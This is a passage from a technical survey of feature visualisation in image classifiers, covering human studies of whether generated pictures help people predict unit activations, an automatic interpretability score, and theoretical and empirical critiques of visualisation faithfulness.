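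Other recent comparisons don't establish which methods recover a known feature. Zhou and colleagues collected ratings on DINOv3 of how clear the pictures were, not whether they were right. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) asks people to predict where a feature responds in a new image, but scores their predictions against an attribution map, which it calls a proxy for the truth. DEXTER recovered known biases, but the other picture-making methods weren't given the same test.

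Running the newer methods on the 2023 network would not take long. At its published speed, EnergyDPS could make ten pictures for each of the 12 known triggers in a little over three hours. Judging by the earlier results, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet should draw apples and sandwiches easily, but its training data contains few emojis and hardly any photographs repainted to look like elephant skin. If it recovered the styles anyway, the 2023 failures would be due more to the searches than to the styles.

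## Can people predict a unit's behaviour from its visualisations?

In the trigger experiments, people had to name a feature that researchers had planted. An ordinary unit has no planted feature, but researchers can check people's predictions about it by computing its activation on new images. If a picture explains the unit, people who have seen the picture should predict those activations better than people who haven't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls this difference "explanation utility" and defines it as the probability of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the probability without it.

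Researchers in Tübingen led three linked studies on this question between 2020 and 2023. Generated pictures helped people predict what a unit would do, but ordinary photographs helped at least as much.

### One trial of the matching task

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested channels of InceptionV1, with pictures from the 2017 pixel recipe. In each trial, participants saw nine reference images on the right that strongly excited one channel and nine on the left that excited it least. In the middle were two new photographs, one from those that excited the channel most and one from those that excited it least. Participants chose which one they thought belonged with the images on the right, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learned the answer. For people with no background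 in AI, the researchers described the images on the right as a computer program's "favorite images" and asked which new photograph would be another favourite.

Suppose the right-hand panel shows a wasp, a taxi, a warning sign and six other things in yellow and black, and the left-hand panel shows snow, clouds and grey walls. One photograph in the middle shows a misty lake, and the other shows a yellow tram with dark windows. Most people would choose the tram. In a trial with synthetic references, the panels contain generated images, perhaps swirls of yellow and black on the right, but the two middle images are still photographs. Someone who guesses has a 50% chance of being right.

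Ten people who knew convolutional networks did this for 45 channels. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references, 92% with photographs, and about half the time with no references. The synthetic images were therefore very informative, but people made more than twice as many mistakes with them as with photographs. People were also less confident with the synthetic images, and took 3.7 seconds longer on average to answer correctly.

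A second experiment used 80 channels and 23 people. The 10 experts did no better than the 13 people without relevant experience. With a full set of references, accuracy was 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. With one exciting image and no left-hand panel, it was 64% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Extra images therefore helped more when they were photographs, perhaps because it is easier to see what nine photographs of different things share than what nine pictures from the same search share, since those tend to look alike.

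Borowski and colleagues also tested whether published visualisations look good only because researchers choose the best ones. People did slightly better on channels that researchers had picked as easy to interpret than on random ones, but the difference was not significant.

The synthetic images activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When the researchers stopped the search at the photographs' level of activation, the images had little contrast and hardly looked like anything. The readable images therefore show what activates a channel far more strongly than ordinary photographs do, but the task is about ordinary photographs.

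### What a correct answer proves

One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as references, because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want explanations of how a network treats natural images. They add that researchers often present optimisation's freedom to depart from natural images as a strength, because it should show more precisely what a unit responds to. Their reply is good for someone who wants to predict what a network does with photographs, but weaker for someone who wants to know what the unit responds to, because people can do well on the matching task without knowing that.

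The channel whose top photographs all show a dog with a tennis ball might respond only to the dog. Even then, someone who believes it responds to the ball would choose a new photograph of a dog with a ball over one of an empty car park. The test photographs contain the same coincidences as the reference photographs, so confusing the cause of the activation with something that accompanies it rarely leads to a wrong answer.

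People can also succeed by elimination. If the left-hand panel is full of corn, the new photograph of corn is probably the wrong answer, whatever the channel responds to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* describes a control experiment whose right-hand panel contained photographs from the middle of the channel's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about it. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on a ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer. Elimination can't explain the whole advantage of photographs, since they also led to better scores when there was no left-hand panel.

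Synthetic images have three possible advantages that the matching task largely ignores:

- They can separate causes that always occur together in photographs, such as the dog and the ball.
- They can show inputs that are missing from the dataset, such as the smiley face in the trigger experiments.
- They require little or no training data, which helps when the original photographs are private.

### Covering part of a photograph

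In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether synthetic images isolate the causes of a unit's activation. They reasoned that people who know what causes an activation should be able to predict the effect of removing that cause. Fel and colleagues later used this prediction task to test MACO, and Görgün and colleagues used it to test VITAL.

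The participant sees nine reference images and chooses which of two partly covered copies of a photograph excites the channel more. The photograph is one of those that excite the channel most. A computer tries a square 90 pixels wide in every position on the photograph, then makes one copy with the square where it lowers the activation most and another with the square where it leaves the activation highest. If one square hides a dog and the other hides a ball, a participant who is wrong about which of them excites the channel will choose the wrong copy.

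The researchers tested 18 channels of InceptionV1, with 50 crowdworkers for each type of reference. Two of the researchers also completed every trial. The table compares the results with those of the matching task.

| Task and participants | No references | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, 10 experts | about 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Matching, 23 people | not tested | 72% | 91% |
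| Covered photographs, crowdworkers | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Covered photographs, two researchers | 62% | 69% | 73% |

Synthetic images raised the crowdworkers' accuracy by 7 percentage points compared with having no reference images, and photographs raised it by the same amount. Accuracy was 67% with a mix of the two and 66% with photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. Simple rules that ignore the channel did nearly as well. Choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible was right 63% of the time, and so was choosing the copy whose square covers the plainer area.

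These results provide no evidence that synthetic images isolate causes better than photographs do. They don't prove that the two are equal, because the margins of error allow a difference of about 5 points in either direction. But a method that clearly separated causes should have gained much more than 7 of the 40 available points. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the small gain, since the researchers who designed the task did only slightly better than the crowdworkers.

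Some trials may have been too hard because the two squares had similar effects on the activation. People tended to do better when the effects were very different. Photographs may also have kept part of their advantage as references, because the covered image was a photograph too.

People who saw synthetic images also agreed with one another less than people who saw photographs did. Their agreement was 0.14, compared with 0.33 for the photograph group, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two groups were equally accurate, so people may be interpreting the same synthetic images differently.

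The occlusion task can't show which of two features a unit responds to when both are in the same part of the image. A square can cover a dog and leave a ball visible, but covering fur also hides the outline of the face beneath it. For InceptionV1's neuron 4e:55, hiding a cat's pointed face would remove both the V shape and the whiskers. Telling such features apart requires a finer edit, such as changing the shape of the face.

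The experiment also leaves the other two advantages untested. Every question used an ImageNet photograph, so the experiment could not measure whether visualisations reveal inputs that ImageNet lacks. It also did not test how useful they are to someone who has a network but none of its training photographs. For that person, a method that gives 82% on the matching task is far better than guessing.

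### Nine networks, and a harder version

If superposition causes much of the mixing in units, larger networks should be easier to interpret. Networks trained on more data also tend to make decisions more like people's. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether larger models or more training data help by running the matching task on nine networks. These ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Two were CLIP models trained on 400 million images, compared with about one million in ImageNet. The researchers picked 84 random units from each network and collected 30 usable answers per unit for each type of reference.

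People were right about 80% of the time for every network when they had photographs as references. No network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, which dates from 2014, and people did slightly worse on the ConvNeXt and the vision transformers. Synthetic images helped less than photographs on every network where the researchers tried both. They helped significantly more on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than on an ordinary one, but still much less than photographs did.

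This is better evidence about photographs than about synthetic images. The researchers left the transformers out of the synthetic trials because Ghiasi and colleagues' method gave readable pictures only when it added strong noise, a step the researchers found hard to justify. For the other networks, they adjusted the number of search steps and the reward for diverse pictures for each unit, but kept the rest of a recipe developed on InceptionV1. They set this reward as high as they could while still exciting the unit at least as much as any photograph. Olah and colleagues had seen such a reward add unrelated details, so this choice may have made some pictures harder to read.

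Small differences in score between networks are also unreliable because people can get some answers by elimination. People scored 83% on the ResNet-50 and 80% on one of the transformers. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* reports that subtracting the control experiment's scores reverses the order, leaving 23 points for the ResNet-50 and 27 for the transformer.

The matching task had used only the most extreme photographs as test images. When Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used less extreme ones, for example at the 99th percentile of the unit's activation, accuracy dropped sharply. With synthetic references on ResNet-50, people scored close to chance on a harder version of the task. About 13,000 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs lie above the 99th percentile. People evidently learn from the reference images about the very top of this group and much less about the rest.

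The harder test would be unfair if a unit responds to something different at lower activations. The researchers found a smooth distribution of activations with no separate peak at the top, and concluded that the unit probably behaves in much the same way throughout. But a smooth distribution may not be enough to show this. CLIP's East Africa neuron, for example, seems to respond to different things at high and medium activations. If many units are like this, pictures of the strongest inputs, whether generated or real, are a poor guide to how units usually behave.

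### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units this way would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel therefore released their dataset, ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability, so that others could develop automatic measures. It contains more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 of which passed all the quality checks. Each response includes the images shown and the person's choice, confidence and reaction time. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) had already tried a simulated version of the human task.

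Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used the new data to check a measure called the Machine Interpretability Score. It relies on DreamSim, a program that rates how similar two images look to people. For each test photograph q, the computer calculates

Δ(q) = average similarity to the exciting references − average similarity to the least exciting references

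If q₊ is the right answer and q₋ the wrong one, the probability of choosing correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Δ(q₊) − Δ(q₋)) / 0.16))

The formula here divides by 0.16. The published version multiplies by 0.16, but then p could never exceed 0.66, well below the scores in the study. Suppose the tram has a similarity of 0.60 to the yellow and black images and 0.30 to the grey ones, while the lake has similarities of 0.35 and 0.40. Then Δ is 0.30 for the tram and −0.05 for the lake, a difference of 0.35, which gives a p of 0.90. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 such trials.

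The score's correlation with human accuracy was 0.80 for individual units, which is nearly as high as possible given the uncertainty in the human figures. For averages over whole networks, it was 0.98. The researchers then used the score to predict which untested units people would find easier. They chose the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring of these units in each of two networks, and 236 new participants found the high-scoring units much easier.

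This let researchers compare 835 networks, which would have cost more than a billion dollars with human participants. InceptionV1 scored as the most readable. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.54. In one ResNet-50, the score rose steeply during the first pass through the training data, then fell as accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple features such as colours, then replaces them with more complex ones.

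The score measures how well a program does the matching task, so it has the task's weaknesses. A unit scores highly if the photographs that activate it most look alike and differ from those that activate it least, even if nobody could say which part of them matters. An untrained network scored above chance, apparently because its units respond to colour. The program can presumably also succeed by elimination. Running it with uninformative references, as in the control experiment with people, would give a baseline for each of the 835 networks and show whether their ranking still holds.

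*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) rates how clear, similar and polysemantic a unit's top examples are, and checks these ratings against user studies. By its measures, smaller and less accurate convolutional networks are usually harder to interpret, yet InceptionV1, which is small and fairly inaccurate, ranks first on the Machine Interpretability Score. Bocini combined a CLIP neuron's selectivity, its effect on the model's output and its stability when images change. This combination was better than selectivity alone at predicting what people recognised, but the study covered only ten neurons.

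Results from the automatic score and from human participants also seem to differ for sparse features. Using the automatic score, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found no systematic difference between the units of one layer and the features of two sparse autoencoders. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) gave 481 people the matching task with photographs as references, and found that directions in activation space were consistently easier to interpret than neurons, especially in deep layers. They also changed the task so that participants could less easily answer by matching the general subject of the photographs.

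The two studies found directions in different ways, which may explain why their results disagree. For each neuron, Colin and colleagues took the 300 photographs that excited it most, extracted ten directions from the network's activations on them, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. People were therefore comparing each neuron with something like its own most common facet, which should be easier to recognise than everything the neuron responds to. People found ResNet-50 easier to read than the older VGG16 only when they judged directions rather than neurons. The nine-network study tested only ordinary units, so it may have missed similar differences.

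### Who has compared the newer methods?

All three of the original studies used the 2017 recipe, so their results may not apply to newer methods. In 2025 and 2026, nobody outside the groups developing the newer methods seems to have run a study comparing them using human participants. Görgün and colleagues, who developed VITAL, ran its recent occlusion study, and Zhou and colleagues organised the blinded ratings of their own method on DINOv3. Bocini had no stake in the pictures he tested, but he asked people to name what they saw rather than predict what the neuron would do.

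The largest recent study with people, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (May 2026), compares networks instead of visualisation methods. Three of its four authors also worked on MACO. Each participant saw a MACO picture together with nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active, so the results can't show how much the generated picture contributed. Some participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond, and others described the feature in words. They no longer chose between two images, so they couldn't succeed by eliminating one.

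The study used sparse-autoencoder features from six vision transformers and analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people. On the clicking task, where chance is 50 and the maximum is 100, a transformer trained on labelled ImageNet images scored 86. The four newer networks of about the same size scored lower: 79.7 for CLIP, 79.6 for DINOv3, 71.4 for SigLIP and 71.0 for DINOv2. This agrees with the 2023 finding, from a different task and kind of unit, that newer networks are no easier to understand. Features that respond to a small area of the image were easier to understand, which may be why DINOv3, whose training encourages such features, did much better than DINOv2.

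People who described DINOv2's features were more confident than those who described any other network's, although its features had the lowest score for clicking and the least agreement between descriptions. The differences in confidence were small, but they are a reason to be careful with studies that ask people only how clear a picture seems, because people can feel that they understand a feature without being able to predict where it will respond.

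## Do visualisations pass through the network as natural images do?

Generated pictures helped people predict a unit's behaviour less than photographs did. The critique *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023) suggests that this may be because the network processes the two kinds of image differently.

Suppose a unit adds the outputs of two earlier units, one for whiskers and one for fine stripes. A photograph of a cat produces 3 from the whisker unit and 0 from the stripe unit, while a generated picture produces 0 and 9. The generated picture excites the unit three times as strongly as the photograph, and it correctly shows that the unit responds to stripes. But it doesn't show that the unit responds to the cat because of its whiskers.

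### Comparing activations layer by layer

To find out how often this happens, Geirhos and colleagues devised a check for class outputs, because training determines what each should respond to. They chose ten random ImageNet classes and used the 2017 recipe to make ten visualisations of each class output in InceptionV1. They then ran the visualisations and ordinary photographs through the network, excluding photographs it misclassified, and recorded the activations at 138 layers and sub-layers.

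They measured the similarity of two images at a layer by Spearman's rank correlation. The computer ranks all the layer's activations from lowest to highest for each image and correlates the two sets of ranks. A result of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. They then rescaled the similarity between pictures and photographs of the same class:

score = (picture to photograph − different classes) / (same class − different classes)

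The last two quantities are the average similarity between photographs of different classes and the average similarity between photographs of the same class. If these were 0.40 and 0.50, and the pictures had a similarity of 0.42 to photographs of their class, the score would be 0.2.

The pictures scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and the score rose in the last third. Pearson's correlation and cosine similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good picture might differ from photographs in the earliest layers, which respond to things like edges, but the low scores continued into layers whose units respond to parts of objects. They conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

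The result doesn't fully support that conclusion. A score of 0 means that a generated cat resembles photographs of cats about as much as a photograph of a pizza does, but the generated picture could still excite only units that some photographs also excite.

The rescaling can also magnify small differences. *Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023) reports a similar comparison, in which the unscaled similarities for visualisations, same-class photographs and different-class photographs stayed close together through most of the network and separated only near the end. In the earlier layers, two photographs of the same class were hardly more alike than two of different classes.

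One reason is that the measure compares activations position by position. The largest layer has 802,816 values, 64 channels at each of 112 by 112 positions. Moving a cat from the left of a photograph to the right changes which of these values are high, even if the same channels detect it. Averaging each channel over the image first would make the comparison less sensitive to layout. The measure also weights all activations equally, including those that hardly affect the class output, so it tests whether whole layers behave alike rather than whether the same earlier units cause the response.

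A reviewer suggested that the visualisations might score badly because they are unlike the training images. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with NINCO, a set of photographs of things outside ImageNet's categories. In all but the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same class produced more similar activations than a visualisation and an ImageNet photograph of its class did. A moderate difference from the training images therefore can't explain the result, although the visualisations may differ from those images much more than anything in NINCO does.

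Some difference from natural images is also desirable. If a unit responds only to the dog in photographs of a dog with a tennis ball, an accurate visualisation of the unit should leave out the ball, and so should produce different activations from the photographs.

### Why the peak doesn't determine the rest

Geirhos and colleagues also ask what we could learn from a perfect search. Let f(x) be a unit's activation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, for an image x whose pixel values also lie between 0 and 1. The search returns the image that excites the unit most, the image that excites it least, and the two activations, f_max and f_min. Let D be any procedure, including a person's judgement, that uses these four results to make a prediction D(x) of f(x) for every image x.

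One simple procedure is to predict the midpoint of f_max and f_min for every image, which is never wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem is that no procedure can guarantee anything better. For every D and every unit f, there is a unit f′ with exactly the same four results for which

max over x of |f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2

This remains true if we know that both f and f′ belong to neural networks.

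The proof needs only two functions of one number. Let x be how pointed a shape is, from 0 to 1, and consider two units whose activations follow straight lines between these values:

| Pointedness x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 1 |
| Unit B | 0 | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 1 |

Both units reach their maximum only at x = 1 and their minimum only at x = 0, so a perfect search returns the same sharp V for both. They differ everywhere in between. A half-pointed shape barely excites A but excites B almost fully, so any single prediction for that shape is wrong by at least 0.49 for one of them. Geirhos and colleagues use a similar pair in which one unit gives exactly 0 at the midpoint and the other exactly 1, which raises the minimum error to half the range.

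The paper then considers cases where we know more about the unit. In the table, "no" means the search results can't guarantee a correct answer for every image.

| What we know about the unit | Exact activation | Activation within a chosen error | Nearer its maximum or minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | no | no | no |
| it belongs to a neural network, even a trained one | no | no | no |
| its activation can't change faster than a known limit | no | no | only if the limit is low |
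| it consists of linear pieces | no | no | no |
| it only rises, or only falls, as the inputs increase | no | no | no |
| it is convex (its graph never bends downwards) | no | no | no |
| it is a weighted sum of several inputs, plus a constant | no | no | no |
| it is a weighted sum of one input, plus a constant | yes | yes | yes |
| it is constant | yes | yes | yes |

The row for several inputs may seem to contradict the earlier rule that the best input for a weighted sum is proportional to its weights. That rule applies when the search limits the overall size of the input. Here each pixel has its own limits, so the search pushes every pixel to 0 or 1 and reveals only the sign of its weight. Take two units with two pixels each:

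s₁ = 0.9 + 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂

s₂ = 0.1 + 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂

Both units reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 1). But when both pixels are 1, the first unit outputs 0.1 and the second outputs 0.9. Geirhos and colleagues note that a regulariser could remove this ambiguity. A search constraint can therefore make a picture more informative as well as more natural.

### What the theorems leave open

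These worst-case results show that a picture can't guarantee a correct prediction, but they don't show that pictures of ordinary networks are usually wrong. People did much better than chance with synthetic images in the matching task. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction between this and the worst-case results, since a person's way of reading a picture may suit the units in the experiment and fail on others with identical pictures. The counterexamples are simple functions, so training could plausibly produce them, but nobody knows how often it does.

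Geirhos and colleagues say that the theorems' argument also extends to top dataset examples, because two units can share their five or ten strongest photographs and differ on the rest. Tagade and Rumbelow point out that ordinary test sets have a similar limitation, since two networks can agree on every test image and disagree on a new one. The theorems therefore can't explain why photographs helped people more than generated pictures did.

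A researcher who has the network is also not limited to the four search results, and could distinguish unit A from unit B by feeding in one half-pointed shape. The picture is still worth considering, but the theorems give good reason to test any interpretation of it on new inputs. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis, and advise combining them with other methods.

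Someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its outputs on photographs hardly change. This makes visualisation unreliable for auditing a network that someone else trained.

If simpler functions are easier to predict from their peaks, people should find the simpler units of a real network easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 InceptionV1 units from the earlier human studies. They started searches from photographs that strongly excited each unit and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps. Units whose gradient turned less at the start were easier for people to interpret (correlation −0.36). The correlation weakened when they included the whole search, and a different measure of straightness was unrelated to interpretability (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary, and their choice to focus on the first few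 steps makes it weaker still.

### Methods that aim for natural activations

Geirhos and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a new visualisation method to run their check on it. Tagade and Rumbelow did so within months. They searched the pixels directly instead of using the Fourier version, and combined a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels with large random shifts, rotations and changes of scale. To choose these transformations, they tried 125 combinations on ResNet-18's "goldfish" class and kept the one whose picture the network processed most similarly to photographs.

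They then made pictures for 11 other classes and compared each picture's activations with the average activations of 100 photographs of its class. The table gives the rank correlation between the two across all layers.

| Network | Generated picture | Photograph of the same class | Photograph of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| InceptionV1 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

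By this measure, the pictures were more typical of their class than real photographs. For three example classes on ResNet-18, pictures from the 2017 recipe scored 0.22 to 0.33, below the average photograph of another class. The choice of movements can't fully explain this result, because "goldfish" was not among the 11 classes and the tuning did not use InceptionV1. But Tagade and Rumbelow selected their settings for high similarity, so a high score is weaker evidence that the pictures are right in other ways.

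*Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and maximises

s(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

Here h(x) is the list of activations in an early layer, so the penalty grows as the image's early activations move away from the photograph's. The researchers repeated the check on InceptionV1 with 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 classes, using Pearson's correlation. They compared each altered photograph with all the photographs of its class except the one it started from. The altered photographs again scored higher than unaltered ones.

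When λ was zero, the images drifted towards the low scores of ordinary visualisations even though they had started as photographs, so much of the improvement must come from the penalty. A very strong penalty gave excellent scores in early layers but worse ones in later layers.

An image can score higher than real photographs just by exaggerating whatever is typical of their class, whether or not the unit responds to all of it. Suppose each photograph's activations are the sum of a pattern shared by the class and an equally strong pattern of its own, unrelated to any other photograph's. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.50. Doubling the shared pattern in one of them raises its correlation with the others to 0.63.

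In a hypothetical example from Geirhos and colleagues, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would produce natural activations throughout the network, but it could still mislead someone into concluding that the unit detects cows.

Something similar seems to have happened with Tagade and Rumbelow's method. They got their high similarity scores by maximising the raw class score. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) reports that they later dropped this objective because it tended to hide planted triggers. Their pictures seem to have left out a feature that changed the network's answers, even though they produced natural activations.

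*Feature Accentuation* warns of a different mistake, which is to treat features added to an image as ones the network found in the original. When a photograph of an iguana was altered to raise the score for "school bus", the network seemed to have found something bus-like in the animal, although the original photograph strongly suppressed that output. The paper therefore recommends showing the changes only in regions that already contribute to the unit's activation.

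They also tested whether their images help people, using 50 units from layer 4e of InceptionV1, the layer that contains the cat-and-car neuron. The 298 participants chose which of two image patches excited a unit more. They were right 50.3% of the time with no explanation, 55.9% with the unit's top dataset example and 58.4% with an altered photograph. The researchers chose cases where the top example differed from the image it was meant to explain, so the altered photographs had a small advantage on cases that suit the method.

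Other methods also constrain activations, but they have no comparable published results. Cammarata's team reportedly tuned its search towards the activation patterns of real images, but the published accounts give no layer-by-layer scores. VITAL matches activations in several layers, and Görgün and colleagues support it mainly with recognition scores and human ratings. They also mapped late-layer activations for five dog breeds in ResNet50. VITAL's pictures fell among the photographs of the right breed, while those from the Fourier search collapsed to a single point away from all the photographs. A map of one late layer can't show what happens in earlier layers. VITAL also might not pass the full check, because its matching ignores where in the image an activation occurs, while the rank correlation depends on it.

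Zhou and colleagues constrain the image instead of the activations inside the network. They call a picture faithful if it excites the feature strongly enough, so two pictures can count as equally faithful even if they excite it through different earlier units. A diffusion model's realistic images may well produce natural activations too, but measuring only the feature's activation can't show whether they do.

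A more direct check would test which earlier units the response depends on. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) does this for feature attribution, which marks the image regions behind a network's decision. There too, an altered image can preserve the output while using different internal features. The paper measures how similar the activations are in each layer, then uses a separate intervention to test whether the output depends on the same features. For a visualisation, a researcher could find the earlier units that contribute most to a class output on photographs, switch them off, and measure the output again for both the photographs and the visualisation. If the output fell sharply for the photographs but hardly at all for the visualisation, the visualisation would be exciting it through other units.
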